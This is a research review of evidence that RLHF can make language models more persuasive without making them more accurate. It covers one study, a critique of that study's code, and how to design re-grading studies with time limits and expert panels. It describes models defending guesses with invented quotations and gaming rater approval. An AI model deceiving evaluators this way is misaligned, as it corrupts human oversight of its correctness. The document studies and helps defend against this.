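The study took its gold labels from the reading benchmark's untimed readers and the programming benchmark's tests, and no expert re-read the models' outputs. This choice made the study affordable and is defensible because both sources had advantages that the raters lacked, but it addresses a narrower question than re-grading would.

The reading label covers only the chosen option, not the argument for it. An output that supported the right option with an invented quotation still counted as correct. This probably happened often. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original models were right about 52% of the time before RLHF and about 50% after, which is what guessing would give. A model that guesses and then writes a defense will produce about as many bad arguments for right options as for wrong ones. An expert judging the whole answer would have failed many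 outputs that the study counted as correct.

Some of the raters' recorded errors may also have been reasonable judgments. If a rater notices that a quotation is fake, distrusts the answer and marks it "unsure", the study counts this as a mistake when the model happened to choose the right option. Such cases may explain part of the rise in wrongful rejections under the task-specific reward, although the published figures can't confirm it.

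The programming labels are stricter than the reading labels in one respect, because a single failed test made a program count as wrong. But nobody judged whether the code was readable or safe to maintain, so a correct but unreadable program passed. The trained model's code had become harder to read, so an experienced reviewer might have rejected some of its programs even if they passed every test.

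### What the critics found in the code

Chandna and colleagues presented their critique at ICLR in 2026. They had meant to extend the study, so they began by running its code on the reading task with the general reward. As in the original study, the reward model's score rose during training while accuracy slipped. But each of their trained models gave the same answer, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B on 88.5% of questions.

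Chandna and colleagues traced this to the passages. The code cut the text off at 482 tokens, although the passages averaged about 5,000 and Llama 2 could take in 4,096. They gave GPT-4o, a more capable model, the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it didn't in about 86 to 88% of cases. That figure is one model's judgment, but it's probably not far off, because GPT-4o answered well over 90% of the questions correctly from the full passages. A model that can't find the answer has to guess, so training can only teach it to defend its guesses.

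The reward model couldn't correct this, because without the passage it couldn't check a quotation or tell a good guess from a bad one. Chandna and colleagues slightly overstate the point when they write that the original paper doesn't mention these features of the setup. An appendix table in that paper lists the task-specific reward model's inputs, and the passage isn't among them. But the table also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, even though that model received part of it, so a reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

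Training on true correctness improved the control's accuracy, which Wen and colleagues took as a sign that their implementation worked. If the control read the same shortened passages, it's unclear how it improved at reading. It may have picked up cues in the wording of the answer options.

The programming setup had milder problems. It cut off the end of about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Reducing the reward for programs that exceed the limit encourages dense code, which might explain some of the loss of readability without any pressure to fool people. Chandna and colleagues didn't test this, but would be somewhat surprised if it accounted for most of the programming result.

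### The corrected run

To see how the faults had affected the results, Chandna and colleagues changed three things. They gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts. They also rewrote the instructions so that the language model reasoned before choosing an option and the reward model was shown which quotations matched the passage word for word. Reward and accuracy now rose together during training, with accuracy going from about 49% to 72%. In the original study, accuracy had stayed near 50%.

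This is good evidence that the original result depended on its setup. A developer who gives the models the text can expect RLHF to improve reading accuracy, at least in this case. But the corrected reward model had the whole passage and a reliable check on quotations, which many raters and reward models lack. The quotation check matters because invented quotations were one of the main ways the original model misled people.

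The critics also ran a version with the new model and instructions but kept the old faults, giving the language model short passages and the reward model none. Accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so by their definition there was no reward hacking. This seems inconsistent with their statement that the faults entirely explain the original pattern, since the pattern didn't return when they put the faults back. The newer model or the new instructions must have mattered too, and the critics didn't test these separately. They argue that the finding is fragile either way, because it disappears with a different model or with modest changes to the instructions.

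That argument is fair about accuracy, but approval gaming doesn't require accuracy to fall. In the original study, accuracy barely changed, but people approved many more of the wrong answers. A model whose accuracy stays at chance while its reward rises may well be learning to argue more persuasively, and only human raters could show whether it is.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so their main result has the same gap. Their model is right on 72% of questions, but nobody knows whether its remaining errors became more convincing. Accuracy could improve while the false-approval rate rises on the questions that both versions get wrong. The critics reasonably reply that a model has to exploit its reward model before it can exploit people, and that the corrected run shows no sign of it exploiting the reward model. But a reward model could still score persuasive wrong answers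 too highly while scoring right answers higher on the whole.

They also did not test the task-specific reward and ran only small exploratory checks on programming. Each corrected run took eight high-end processors about three days, and the team could do only one at a time. They expect the task-specific reward to fail for the same reasons. This seems likely because that reward model never saw the passage, even in training.

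### Whether the effect was unintended

The forum version of the critique, which Chandna and colleagues posted on December 1, 2025, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say the shortened passages are realistic because popular training software cuts off long inputs and many companies can't afford to train on long texts, even if the leading laboratories can. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

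The second defense is only partly convincing. The study's own raters had the passage and three minutes to search it, which is much better than not having it. The judges whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model didn't see the whole story either, but they had help that the reward model lacked, such as an opposing argument or a tool that verified quotations. Still, the situation is plausible. When someone asks a chatbot about a diet for pancreatic cancer, a reward model scoring the reply usually has no leaflet to check it against.

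The two sides also use "unintended" differently. The original researchers mean that they never prompted, trained or rewarded the model to deceive people. They built a reward with known weaknesses, and the model came to deceive human raters. They describe the work as a "model organism", a system that researchers deliberately build with a problem in order to study it, and they accept that intention is a matter of degree. The critics call a result unintended only if it arises in training that a competent developer would carry out.

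The researchers are right on the first meaning, because nothing in their rewards mentions deceiving anyone. But Wen and colleagues claimed more in the published paper, where they wrote that they studied a "standard RLHF pipeline" and behavior that "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices", and contrasted this with earlier work that used rewards designed to be exploited. Readers wouldn't guess from this description that the reward model's blindness was part of the design. Other researchers took the description at face value. *The Policy Cliff*, a theoretical paper from July 2025, cites the gain of 9.4 points in approval and the loss of 1.8 in correctness, and describes the illusion as "inherent in standard RLHF pipelines". Both numbers come from the same setting in which the critics later got the opposite result for accuracy.

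### What still stands

The critique doesn't undermine the central observation about people. Screened raters, paid for accuracy and unaware of which version they were judging, approved many more wrong outputs from the trained models than from the starting ones. The faults in the code concern how the models came to write such outputs, but they don't make the outputs any less misleading to readers. The useful finding for anyone designing a re-grading study is that approval can rise by 6 to 14 points with little or no gain in correctness, and raters who are trying hard may not notice.

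It's much less certain that ordinary RLHF causes this, or causes it to this extent. For reading, the evidence now supports the claim that training can make a model more persuasive but no more accurate if the model can't find the right answer and the reward can't distinguish it from wrong answers. How often real training meets those conditions is an open question, though it probably does so more often for medical or legal advice than for questions about a supplied text. The critique weakens the programming result less, but that result rests on ten raters and a reward made of two easy tests, so it's better evidence about training on weak tests than about training on human preferences.

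No later study appears to have repeated the human evaluation, but two have tested parts of the argument on people. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained a Llama model to write sales descriptions that appealed to a simulated audience, then showed real people descriptions from before and after training. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This supports one part of the argument, that a model trained to please simulated people can also get better at pleasing real ones. The comparison measured the effect of training on preference, but not whether the preferred descriptions were less accurate.

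*RLHS* (2025) compared two trained models that gave shopping advice. One had learned from ordinary immediate feedback and the other from feedback that took simulated later outcomes into account. Participants were marginally more satisfied with the first model right after the conversation, but significantly more satisfied with the second once they had learned how their purchases turned out. So better information can reverse people's ranking of two models. However, the comparison didn't include a model from before training, and these ratings measured satisfaction rather than correctness.

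The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers would draw 250 questions, oversampling those that both the critics' corrected model and its starting version get wrong, and have blinded raters judge both models' answers. At three minutes each, the 500 verdicts would take 25 hours, and raters' pay would total at most $1,500 at the original rates. If the false-approval rate rose again, the original finding would no longer depend on the faulty code. If the rate stayed level, the critics' case would cover the effect on human raters as well as accuracy, at least for reading questions.

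## Setting how much time and information each grader gets

Wen and colleagues gave their raters three minutes to judge an answer to a reading question and ten to judge a program. The raters might have approved fewer wrong outputs with more time, so the study's false-approval rates describe people working under these limits. An evaluator planning a re-grading study has to set separate time limits for the raters and the re-graders and decide what evidence each group can see.

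### How a time limit creates errors

A 5,000-token passage contains roughly 3,750 English words. Assuming a rater reads 250 words a minute, they get through 750 words in three minutes. If the model's argument is 150 words long, that leaves time for 600 words of the passage, or 16% of it. Even a fast reader, at 400 words a minute, would get through only 28%.

The rater therefore has to sample paragraphs. Suppose the argument relies on a misleading quotation, and one paragraph elsewhere in the passage refutes it. A rater who sampled at random would see that paragraph about 16% of the time. If the refutation took two separate paragraphs, the rater would see both less than 3% of the time. Real raters do better because they search for key words. But many of those key words come from the model's argument, and they tend to lead the rater to paragraphs that support the argument.

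Raters who can't check an answer's substance also rely more on surface cues, such as whether it sounds confident. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide.

When raters grade programs, a time limit restricts how many tests they can write. If a rater needs four minutes to understand the problem and two minutes to write and check each test, ten minutes allows three tests. A bug that affects 10% of inputs would go undetected 73% of the time with three randomly chosen tests, 35% of the time with ten and 4% of the time with thirty. But hurried raters tend to write easy tests rather than random ones, as the raters in Wen and colleagues' study did, so writing more of these may not help.

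### Hurried and untimed readers in QuALITY

Wen and colleagues took their reading questions from *QuALITY*, a benchmark whose makers had measured how hurrying affects readers. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) recruited 45 crowd workers who had passed a reading test and invited all of them to do two jobs. In the hurried job, a worker read a question and its four answer options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the passage. The passage then disappeared, and the worker had five more seconds to answer. Five workers did this for each question. They answered correctly 48.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

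In the untimed job, three to five workers read the whole passage and answered all 20 questions about it. Their individual answers matched the final label 91.2% of the time, which slightly overstates their accuracy because their own votes helped set the label. For a fairer check, Pang and colleagues had three new people answer each of 367 questions, and the majority vote was right 93.5% of the time. A majority vote is usually more accurate than one person's answer, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 48.2% either. Still, the gap is very large, and both jobs drew on the same pool of workers, so a difference in knowledge can't explain much of it. Neither job included AI arguments meant to persuade the workers, so the gap shows the effect of hurrying alone.

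Pang and colleagues used the two jobs to sort the questions. They kept a question if a majority agreed on the answer and most untimed readers found it clear. They labelled it hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong, which was true of 3,360 of the 6,737 questions. An evaluator who wants to study time pressure could sample from the hard half, but the resulting false-approval rate wouldn't apply to ordinary questions. Some questions are in the hard half by luck. If each of five hurried readers has an even chance of answering a question correctly, there is a 50% chance that most of them will get it wrong.

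Under the same time limit, hurried readers were right 39.5% of the time in the first round and 58.4% in the last, probably because they found better ways to search, though removing inaccurate workers may have contributed. Raters in a re-grading study should therefore practice before their verdicts count.

The hurried readers may have answered some questions correctly by using clues in the answer options instead of the passage. A language model that saw only the questions and options got 43.3% of the test questions right, so the wording of the options must contain such clues.

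Workers on the untimed job took about 50 to 60 minutes for a passage and its 20 questions, or two and a half to three minutes per question, which is about as long as Wen and colleagues allowed for each output. An evaluator who gives one grader many different questions about the same passage can therefore let the grader read all of it without spending much more time per output, although checking a model's argument would take longer than choosing an option.

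### Why records of time spent can mislead

Most annotation software records how long each verdict took, but Beck and colleagues' study shows that checking whether slower raters were more accurate can settle little. They asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse-gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in some. Participants worked at their own pace.

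Beck and colleagues' experiment could be used to argue that spending more time doesn't affect accuracy, improves it or reduces it, depending on the analysis. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy (below 0.04). But when the researchers adjusted for demographics, attitudes toward AI and the experimental conditions, people who took longer were more accurate. They approved fewer wrong figures, though they also rejected more right ones. When the researchers compared tables instead of people and left out two very hard tables, they found slightly lower accuracy on the tables that people spent longer on.

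Time spent also reflects how hard an item is, so none of these comparisons shows what would happen if an evaluator gave the same people more time. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three people scored each item, and they took considerably longer on items that split them two to one than on items where all three agreed. Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, reanalyzed a large set of image labels that people had made without a time limit. Of 2,543 people, 2,425 spent longer on average on the images they got wrong. Presumably the difficulty of those images caused both the longer times and the mistakes.

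Graders also differ in how long they take. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared the same 60 pairs of stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The two stories in a pair ran to about 900 words, so the fastest annotator must have read at least 500 words a minute or so, since the recorded time also included rating. A three-minute limit would have left that person's work unchanged but cut the slowest person's time by more than half. Some recorded times also don't reflect time spent working. The longest response in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* lasted more than 24 hours, against a median of 4.1 seconds.

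More time may also not help graders catch some errors. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of figures that didn't fit the definitions shown on the screen. They could have spent longer on the definitions, but a flat fee gave them a reason to hurry. The researchers offered half of them a bonus for ranking in the most accurate tenth, and accuracy didn't improve. The bonus was small, but this suggests that the problem was more a lack of understanding than a lack of effort.

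### What happens when researchers assign the time

Lim and colleagues randomly assigned 30 people to see photographs of dogs for 100, 1,000 or 2,500 milliseconds and asked them to choose the breed from a list of ten. After the researchers merged two terrier breeds that were hard to tell apart, average accuracy rose from 88.3% at 100 milliseconds to 97.8% at 1,000. It was no higher at 2,500 milliseconds, where it averaged 96.0%.

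Accuracy may even have fallen slightly at the longest time limit, but with ten people in each group this could be chance. Boredom may also explain it, since people had to wait for the picture to disappear before answering, and four in the group with the longest limit complained that the task was too slow. A re-grading study can avoid this problem by letting graders submit early.

Viewing time affected accuracy more on difficult images than it did on average. When the dog appeared small in the frame, accuracy was 68.8% at 100 milliseconds and 95.0% at 1,000. An evaluator who chose a time limit based on average accuracy could set it too short for the outputs where errors are hardest to see.

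Lim and colleagues also found that voting made up for hurrying. When at least two of three people given 100 milliseconds agreed on a label, that label was right 99.6% of the time. But only about 161 of the 250 images reached that level of agreement, compared with 212 when people had 1,000 milliseconds. Voting worked because hurried people made different mistakes about the same dog, so it wouldn't correct a mistake they shared.

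A time limit can also improve judgments. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, asked crowd workers whether documents were relevant to a search topic and compared their verdicts with those of editors. Limiting the time improved the verdicts, and the best limit was 25 to 30 seconds per document. Maddalena (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, reports the same unexpected benefit across four experiments. Perhaps a limit keeps people's attention on the task. But the best limit for one kind of task is a poor guide to the best limit for another, because a reader can often tell at a glance what a document is about, while checking an argument can mean reading a whole source.

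### Experts often work to a limit too

Expert graders may have limited time. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used trained workers and subject experts to judge whether AI systems had completed real freelance projects, such as product designs and architectural drawings. The projects had taken human professionals 28.9 hours on average. The researchers asked graders to spend no more than 20 minutes comparing an AI's work with a professional's, and no more than 30 minutes comparing the work of two AIs. The graders took an average of 11.4 and 17.4 minutes respectively, and a few went over the limit.

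These averages suggest that the limits were long enough for most projects, but they combine reviews of bad work, which take a few minutes, with full inspections of good work. Mazeika and colleagues told graders to stop and fail a project as soon as they found a critical flaw, which saves time without changing the verdict if the flaw is real. The AI systems tested in 2025 often made glaring errors, and the researchers expected grading to take longer as the work improved. A limit that is generous for obvious failures may be too short for a polished project with one hidden fault, which is the kind most likely to be wrongly approved.

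To guard against grading errors, the researchers audited every case in which a grader had judged the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Two of them also re-graded work from 50 random projects and found no wrongful rejections. An evaluator who can't give every output a long time limit could similarly start with a short one and give a second, longer inspection to outputs that pass.

Time limits for commercial raters also vary. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relays a Bloomberg report that people rating Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reprints a Guardian article about people who rate Gemini, Bard's successor. One of them first had 30 minutes per task, and later 15, to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. Reading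 500 words takes about two minutes, so the change cut her time for fact-checking and rating from about 28 minutes to 13.

In a re-grading study, ordinary raters should get the same time limit as the people who supplied the training data, because a shorter limit would exaggerate the raters' errors and a longer one would hide them. If the developer changed the limit partway through, as in the Gemini rater's case, the evaluator should test both limits.

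### Information as a separate lever

Extra time doesn't help a grader who lacks a necessary fact and can't look it up. The shopping experiment in *RLHS* isolates this problem better than most studies because the same people gave ratings before and after learning a fact. Each of the 200 participants received a shopping task with a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. The product features were hidden, so participants had to ask a chatbot about them. They decided whether to buy something and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

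The researchers also scored each decision by its "true utility":

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the person bought nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product failed the requirement} \\ p_{\min}/p & \text{if it met the requirement} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the price paid and $p_{\min}$ is the lowest price of any product that met the requirement. Someone who paid $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

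Half of the participants used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used the one trained on feedback after simulated outcomes.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before participants learned the outcome, the two chatbots looked equally good to them. Learning the fact about the product lowered their rating of the first chatbot by more than a point, although they had gained no expertise. Being asked twice can't explain the drop, because their rating of the second chatbot hardly changed. For the first chatbot, the researchers found no significant correlation between immediate ratings and true utility.

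The experiment compared two chatbots trained on feedback from simulated customers, played by a larger language model, rather than from real people. The researchers checked the simulation on ten scenarios, each with 30 people, and its preference matched the majority's every time. That is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as about 74%.

Re-graders need information about what an output left out as well as what it claimed. In one example from *RLHS*, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on feedback given after outcomes were known mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. A grader who learned the outcome would only confirm that the racks were adjustable. The grader would need the full product list to see that the customer could have paid $180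 less.

### A design that separates time from knowledge

To find out why raters approve wrong outputs, an evaluator can have four groups judge the same outputs: lay raters with a time limit, lay raters without one, experts with the limit and experts without it. All four groups should see the same evidence and answer the same question, and nobody should judge the same output twice. The evaluator should randomly assign the time limit among the lay raters and, separately, among the experts. The comparison between lay raters and experts is weaker because the evaluator can't randomly assign expertise, and experts may differ in other ways, such as being more careful or more used to finding fault.

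The gold labels have to come from a source other than the untimed experts, such as hidden tests or a separate panel. If those experts supplied the labels, their measured error rate would be zero by definition, and their mistakes would count against the other three groups.

The table gives invented false-approval rates for five possible results.

| Lay, timed | Lay, untimed | Expert, timed | Expert, untimed | Likely explanation |
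|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 45% | 15% | Raters lack time |
| 50% | 45% | 20% | 15% | Raters lack knowledge |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 15% | Either time or knowledge is enough |
| 50% | 45% | 45% | 15% | Graders need both |
| 50% | 48% | 47% | 45% | Something else is missing |

If raters lack only time, hiring experts but keeping the time limit would be a waste. If they lack only knowledge, experts can work quickly. If either more time or expertise is enough, the choice depends on price. If graders need both, a cheaper study that provides only one would be misleading, because it would find almost no improvement.

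When neither more time nor more knowledge helps, the graders are most likely missing information. The evaluator can test this by giving some graders in each group an additional source, such as the product list in the dishwasher example. If that doesn't help either, the gold labels may be wrong or the question may be poorly worded.

A lower false-approval rate can also mean that graders have become stricter about everything, as the slower participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment apparently were. The evaluator should therefore also check how many right outputs each group approves. If untimed raters reject 30 percentage points more of the wrong outputs than timed raters do, but also 25 points more of the right ones, the extra time has mostly made them stricter.

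To measure the effect of training, researchers need all four groups to judge outputs from before and after it. Suppose the false-approval rate rises from 35% to 50% among timed lay raters but stays at 20% among untimed ones. Then training has made errors harder to catch quickly, and a longer time limit would remove the effect. If the rate also rises among untimed experts, the errors have become more convincing even to them, and neither a longer limit nor expert graders will be enough.

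Graders who earn a fixed fee per output will limit their own time even when the evaluator sets no limit. Paying them by the hour removes the incentive to rush. The evaluator should also report how long the untimed groups took, so that readers can tell whether they used the extra time.

### Finding the point where more time stops changing verdicts

Testing only two time limits can show that time matters, but finding out how much is enough takes more. The evaluator can randomly assign graders to several limits, each double the last. Suppose the false-approval rate is 60% at 3 minutes, 45% at 6, 31% at 12 and 29% at 24. Most of the improvement comes within the first 12 minutes, and a longer limit would take more grader time for little gain. The false approvals that remain at 24 minutes probably happen because graders lack knowledge or information.

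Graders may still be changing their verdicts even when the average approval rate is nearly flat. Between 12 and 24 minutes, they might reverse 6 approvals and 4 rejections per 100 wrong outputs. That would change 10 verdicts but lower the approval rate for those outputs by only 2 points. To detect this, the evaluator can ask each grader for a provisional verdict at 12 minutes and a final one at 24. Giving an early verdict may make people reluctant to change it, so another group should give only a final verdict. If the two groups' final verdicts differ in accuracy, asking for the early verdict has affected the result.

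A simpler warning sign is how many graders use up their time. In the study by Wen and colleagues, raters on the reading task typically used all three minutes, so a longer limit might well have changed their verdicts. Graders in the *Remote Labor Index* mostly finished early, so the limit is less likely to have mattered, though some may have stopped because they wrongly thought they had seen enough.

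Re-graders' time limits should be based on a trial with outputs the model produced after training. If training has removed the obvious errors, the remaining ones take longer to find, so a limit that was long enough for the earlier version's mistakes could be too short.

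## Choosing the expert panel

The raters' measured error rates depend on who re-grades their verdicts. If raters approve 100 answers, one panel may find errors in 20 of them and another in 50. Several studies have had different kinds of people grade the same outputs, which gives some idea of how much the choice of panel matters. They all used fixed outputs, so even a large gap between two groups of graders isn't evidence that training made errors more convincing.

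### Careful readers without special training

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) compared crowd workers' error judgements with their own. They gave language models hidden instructions to write in a particular style, such as assertively or cautiously, and collected summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowd workers checked each response for seven kinds of error. The researchers then carefully annotated 300 examples for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of responses in which each group found a factual error, excluding responses that refused the request.

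| Style | Crowd workers | Researchers | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16 points |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22 points |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5 points |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14 points |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20 points |

The researchers found factual errors slightly more often in assertive responses than in ordinary ones, but the crowd workers reported them only half as often in assertive responses as in ordinary ones. The crowd workers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate for cautious responses, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate for assertive ones.

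The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The 300 examples were spread over five styles, or about 60 per style, so the 24.6% figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. The "experts" had also written the instructions and expected assertive text to fool readers, and they could probably recognize the style of what they were grading. They acknowledge that their annotations aren't strictly unbiased.

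Part of the shortfall may come from how the researchers combined the crowd's verdicts. In their first experiment, they took the most common of four verdicts on each output and averaged ties. The second experiment used a similar setup. If each worker independently notices 30% of errors, this rule records only about 22% of them.

The researchers were probably more careful than the crowd workers rather than more knowledgeable, since expertise in language models doesn't help anyone check a how-to guide. The crowd workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence for checking two responses and typically made over £13 an hour, so they usually spent less than three minutes on each pair. They weren't simply careless, though, because in the first experiment they marked down a response to the wrong prompt more than 97% of the time.

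Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, deliberately put factual errors in some answers, so they knew which were wrong. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length, factual errors and quality of English, then corrected the results by hand. One answer with major errors advised people under stress to drink ten cups of coffee a day and to practice "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

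Judges then compared the versions in pairs. They were 377 crowd workers and 20 "experts", who held a master's degree from an English-speaking country but weren't specialists in the subjects. Wu and Aji turned each group's choices into Elo ratings, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Long answers with several major errors were rated 1025 by the crowd and 892 by the experts. Short correct answers were rated 970 by the crowd and 1029 by the experts. So the crowd would be expected to prefer the long, wrong answer about 58% of the time, and the experts the short, correct one about 69% of the time.

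The experts judged only 200 pairs, with each version appearing in about 33 of them, so the versions' ratings are rough. The experts also rated long answers with one minor error above short correct ones, by 1137 to 1029. But each expert spent only about two minutes per comparison, so a modest increase in care or education seems to have reversed the crowd's ranking of the worst answers. Even when asked only about accuracy, the crowd still rated short answers with major errors about the same as short correct ones.

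Both studies used models from 2023, so their error rates don't describe current models, but they remain a useful warning about how to screen graders. Hosking and colleagues admitted only workers with a 100% approval record on the recruitment site, and Wu and Aji required a 99% success rate over more than 5,000 assignments. A good record presumably showed that earlier employers had accepted the person's work, perhaps without checking it closely.

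### Professionals and specialists

Research on chatbots uses the word "expert" loosely. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) counted 58 labelers as experts because most were graduate students. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the voting website that supplied some of Wen and colleagues' training data, and it also used graduate students as experts. Two of them re-judged a random sample of votes from contests between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per contest.

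The voters agreed with the students in 73–83% of cases, and the students agreed with each other in 79–90%. These figures are less reassuring than they look because GPT-4-Turbo usually won. Against Llama 2, it won 81% of the time according to the voters and 89% according to one student. Ignoring ties, two people who picked it at those rates without looking at the answers would agree about 75% of the time. The voters and that student agreed 73% of the time.

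The result of an expert check can depend heavily on who does the grading. GPT-4-Turbo won 76% of its contests against GPT-3.5 according to the voters, 83% according to one student and 89% according to the other. The voters therefore understated its win rate by about twice as much when thei second student's grades are the reference as when the first's are.

More experienced graders don't necessarily disagree with ordinary raters more often. *BigCodeArena* (2025) describes a similar site where people can run the programs that models write. Two programmers with more than five years' experience re-judged 470 sessions and agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time. They agreed with each other 83.2% of the time, so one of them agreed with the voters more often than with the other programmer. Perhaps seeing a program run gives voters most of the information they need, and many people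 who visit such a site can probably program.

A medical study allows a comparison by years of experience. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three doctors graded answers to 70 medication questions that hospital staff had sent to an advice center. For each question, they saw one answer from the center's own doctors and one from ChatGPT 3.5, an early model, and reported whether each contained factual errors.

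| Grader | Experience | Errors found in ChatGPT's answers | Errors found in doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Beginner", internal medicine and clinical toxicology | 1 year | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| "Advanced", internal medicine | 4 years | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| "Expert", clinical pharmacology | 23 years | 55.7% | 17.1% |

If ordinary raters had approved all 70 of ChatGPT's answers, the error share among approved outputs would have been 33%, 46% or 56%, depending on who re-graded them. Krichevsky and colleagues write that the detection rates reflected the graders' expertise, but the beginner found more errors than the colleague with four years' experience, possibly because toxicology is closer to the subject of the questions than general internal medicine is. But there was only one grader at each level, so the differences could also be personal. For example, the graders sometimes counted omissions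 as errors, and one of them may have done so more readily than the others.

Two further problems affect all three sets of verdicts. The graders had co-written the study, and they could tell which answers came from ChatGPT almost every time. Each of them preferred the doctors' answer in at least 97% of cases. This preference is understandable, because ChatGPT made serious mistakes, such as describing Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. But graders who know the source may look harder for errors in one set of answers.

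Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, found the opposite preference. They asked 52 physicians to rank three anonymous answers to patients' questions from an online forum. GPT-4's answer placed above the physician's in 118 of 150 rankings. The nine physicians with more than 15 years in practice also ranked the AI answers higher on average.

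These results are compatible because the forum questions came from patients, the model was newer, and the human answers were forum posts rather than advice that a senior doctor had approved. Physicians in the survey were also told that there was no right or wrong order, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. Each physician received randomly chosen questions, so a surgeon could have ranked answers about psychiatry. When ranking answers outside their specialty, even experienced doctors give opinions closer to an informed reader's than to a specialist's.

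Experts may also disagree about the right answer. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts and a crowd judge 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another replied. The graders answered 21 questions, such as whether the reply gave practical advice. The experts were the most consistent group. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their median agreement was about 0.77 on practical advice but only 0.29 on whether the reply communicated an understanding of the other person's experience. On a question like the second, the raters' measured errors depend heavily on which expert's answer is treated as correct. People wrote all the replies, so the study is about judging empathy in general rather than AI outputs.

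### Surge AI's re-grade of LMArena votes

Chatbot Arena has since become a company, LMArena. Surge AI, which supplies expert raters to AI developers, reported re-grading 500 of LMArena's votes and disagreeing with 52% of them, in a post that the content tracker Plushcap dates to December 1, 2025. In one example, voters preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan (about 64 square inches) is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one (117 square inches). In the other, the winning answer misplaced a line that Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*.

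Both examples are convincing, and a non-specialist could check them. But the main text of the post doesn't say who did the re-grading, how Surge chose the 500 votes, whether the graders knew which answer had won, or how often they agreed. Surge may have released more, since a commenter in the Hacker News discussion of the post, also titled *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, mentions a sample of 100 questions and answers.

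How Surge counted ties also matters. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor to the site can vote for either answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". If Surge counted only votes and verdicts that picked a winner, 52% disagreement would mean that the voters did slightly worse than a coin toss. If it counted every option, a grader who thought both answers were bad would disagree with every voter who picked a winner.

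In *VisionArena* (2024), which covers questions about images, three experts labeled 100 contests. They disagreed with the voters 28% of the time when ties were excluded and 44% when they were included. The experts were PhD students, and they disagreed with one another almost as often.

| Re-grading | Re-graders | Disagreed with voters | Disagreed with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chatbot Arena* | Graduate students | 17–27% | 10–21% |
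| *VisionArena*, without ties | PhD students | 28% | 23% |
| *VisionArena*, with ties | PhD students | 44% | 41% |
| *BigCodeArena* | Experienced programmers | 14–20% | 17% |
| Surge AI | – | 52% | – |

Interpreting Surge's figure requires knowing whether its protocol counted ties. If it did, the figure is 8 points above the comparable one for *VisionArena*, and most of the disagreement could be the ordinary kind that also occurs between experts. If it didn't, the figure is almost twice the highest no-ties figure in the table, and something was badly wrong with either the votes or the re-grading.

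Surge blames the disagreement on voters, who it says skim the answers for two seconds. That could explain some of the disagreement, but Surge's main text includes no timing data. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) distinguishes careless votes from arbitrary ones, which people cast when two answers are about equally good, and warns that the two are often indistinguishable in the data. Arbitrary votes probably become more common as the leading models become more alike, so the disagreement rate could rise without voters becoming more careless.

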